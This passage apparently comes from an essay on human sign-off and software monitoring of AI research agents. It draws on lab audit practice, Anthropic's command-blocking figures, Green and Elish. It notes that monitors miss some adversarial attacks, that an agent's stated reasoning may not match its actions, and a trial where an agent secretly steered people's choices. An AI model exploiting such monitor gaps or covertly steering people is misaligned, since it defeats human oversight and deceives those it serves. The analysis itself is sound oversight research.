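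Pistillo and colleagues want governments to ask for the share of planted flaws that get past both software and people. As a precedent, they cite clinical laboratories, which test patients' samples and must also process samples whose known results are not disclosed to them, or face sanctions. They warn that such tests probably overstate how well reviewers perform, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test.

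Strictly, though, the prediction is too strong, because a second independent reader can also reveal a hit rate. Anthropic ran its software on the same 1,053 dangerous commands. It blocked 937, and people had refused 137 of those:

137 ÷ 937 = 14.6%

Someone who didn't know how many dangerous commands there were could have used this to estimate the testers' hit rate and come close to the true 13.6%. The estimate is slightly high because the commands that the software missed were also hard for people, who caught only 6 of those 116. The method needs plenty of faults, and someone has to confirm that each is real. A company with ten faults a year would still have to plant more.

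### Where agents differ from analysts

The conditions that made audit trail review hard are all present in research run by AI agents. Faults are rare. Anthropic's software screened more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026 and blocked about one in 47,000. Most entries are dull. The pressure to release is at least as strong as in a drug factory, since Anthropic reports that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person to answer.

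But runs are easy to repeat. A discarded plate at Eurofins is gone, whereas a company can often rerun an agent's experiment overnight. Suppose an agent tries 20 variants of a training method and none has any effect. If chance moves each score up or down with a standard deviation of half a point, the best of the 20 will on average look about 0.9 points better than it is. When the company reruns the winner with fresh random numbers, the apparent gain shrinks to about zero, without anyone reading a log. Laboratories rarely have such an easy check. Rerunning doesn't help, however, with deleted test questions, experiments that cost millions, or actions on somebody else's computer.

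Agents that are copies of one model share their faults, so thousands of them may have a single set of habits, whereas fifty analysts in a laboratory have fifty. This makes sampling more useful, because when a reader finds a habit in one run, software can search all the others for it and the company can correct it once. Shared habits also make a change of model more dangerous than staff turnover, because an update may give every agent a new habit at once, after the filter and the readers have been trained on the old ones. If the monitor is a copy of the same model, it may overlook the same errors as the agents it reads.

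The largest difference is that software can now judge what it reads, which the laboratories' filter rules couldn't do. In Anthropic's test, software that weighed each command in context blocked 89% of the dangerous ones. Adding a human reader would have raised that to only 89.6%, even though the readers had the command in front of them and time to read it. The case for human readers in laboratories rests on their judgement, which added almost nothing in this test.

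The 89% result needs qualifying because Anthropic's article includes no false alarm rate for the software in this test, and a filter can catch 89% of dangerous commands just by blocking enough commands. The test commands were clearly dangerous, which is the easy case. The software at first missed 12% of Apollo's harder, deliberately adversarial attacks, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Spotting a dangerous command is also much simpler than recognising that five hours of exploration were too few for a research question, which took an expert in the study by Kirgis and colleagues.

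The last difference makes the reader's job harder, because an agent writes paragraphs of reasoning that may not match what it did. It isn't clear whether that text helps reviewers. A company could test this by planting faults in two sets of logs, removing the agents' reasoning from one set, and comparing the share of faults reviewers find in each. If reviewers did better without the reasoning, they should look at the actions first and read the explanation afterwards.

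### Should a person have to sign?

Purolea's excuse, that the AI agent had never mentioned process validation, is the best argument for FDA's demand that a person clear an agent's output. If a company could rely on that excuse, nobody would be responsible for the gap. A mandatory signature makes a named person responsible for the decision and briefly pauses the work. It may also make the signer more careful, though the evidence above isn't encouraging on that point.

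*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policies, 23 of them laws or bills, that call for people to oversee algorithms used by public bodies. In a typical case, a judge receives a computed risk score and decides whether to release a defendant before trial. Green finds two flaws in these policies. First, most research suggests that people can't reliably provide the oversight required. Second, the policies make matters worse, because an agency can adopt a faulty algorithm on the grounds that a person will check it, and both the agency and the vendor can shift the blame to that person.

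In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes how a person who had little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish developed the idea by studying accidents with complex automated systems and the press coverage that followed.

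A research company could build one. If an employee signs off 200 runs a day, 250 days a year, and one run in a thousand is faulty, the employee will see 50 faulty runs a year. At a hit rate of 13.6%, the employee catches about seven of them and signs off the other 43. When one of those causes harm, the company has the signature of someone who had perhaps two minutes to check each run.

A defender of signatures can fairly answer that Green's cases are unusually hard, because a judge can't check a forecast against the future, while a reviewer of research can open the data and rerun the code. But Anthropic's testers had everything they needed on the screen and still approved the dangerous command more than eight times out of ten. More recent evidence also supports Green on decisions that involve weighing options. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which 86% of the time people chose the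 option that their AI agent had secretly been told to favour.

FDA held Purolea's quality unit responsible although nobody there had properly cleared the documents, so a company can be answerable without a signature on every item. A signature adds an individual to blame, and Elish objects to blaming someone who had no control. The company could instead require a senior person to sign for the review system as a whole: how many runs each reviewer gets, what the filter skips, and what share of planted faults people catch. Unlike the reviewer at the end of the queue, who controls none of these things, that person can change them all.

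Pistillo and colleagues would keep individual approval for a short list of decisions whose effects are severe or hard to reverse, such as starting a very large training run, releasing a model or weakening the monitoring of agents. Similarly, Anthropic made automatic approval the default but still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The difference between 3% and 39% rejections is some evidence that people do better with a few important questions than with hundreds of small ones.

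Green, too, would keep human oversight, but he proposes that an agency should first justify in writing why an algorithm is appropriate and show evidence that the planned oversight works. He also wants the public to be able to review and approve this before the agency uses the algorithm. For a research company, the natural evidence would be the share of deliberately flawed proposals that the people in charge reject, a measure Pistillo and colleagues suggest. This would be hard to collect, because a company might decide on only twenty proposals a year and could slip in perhaps ten flawed ones before everybody expected them. If the people in charge rejected seven of the ten, their true rejection rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%.
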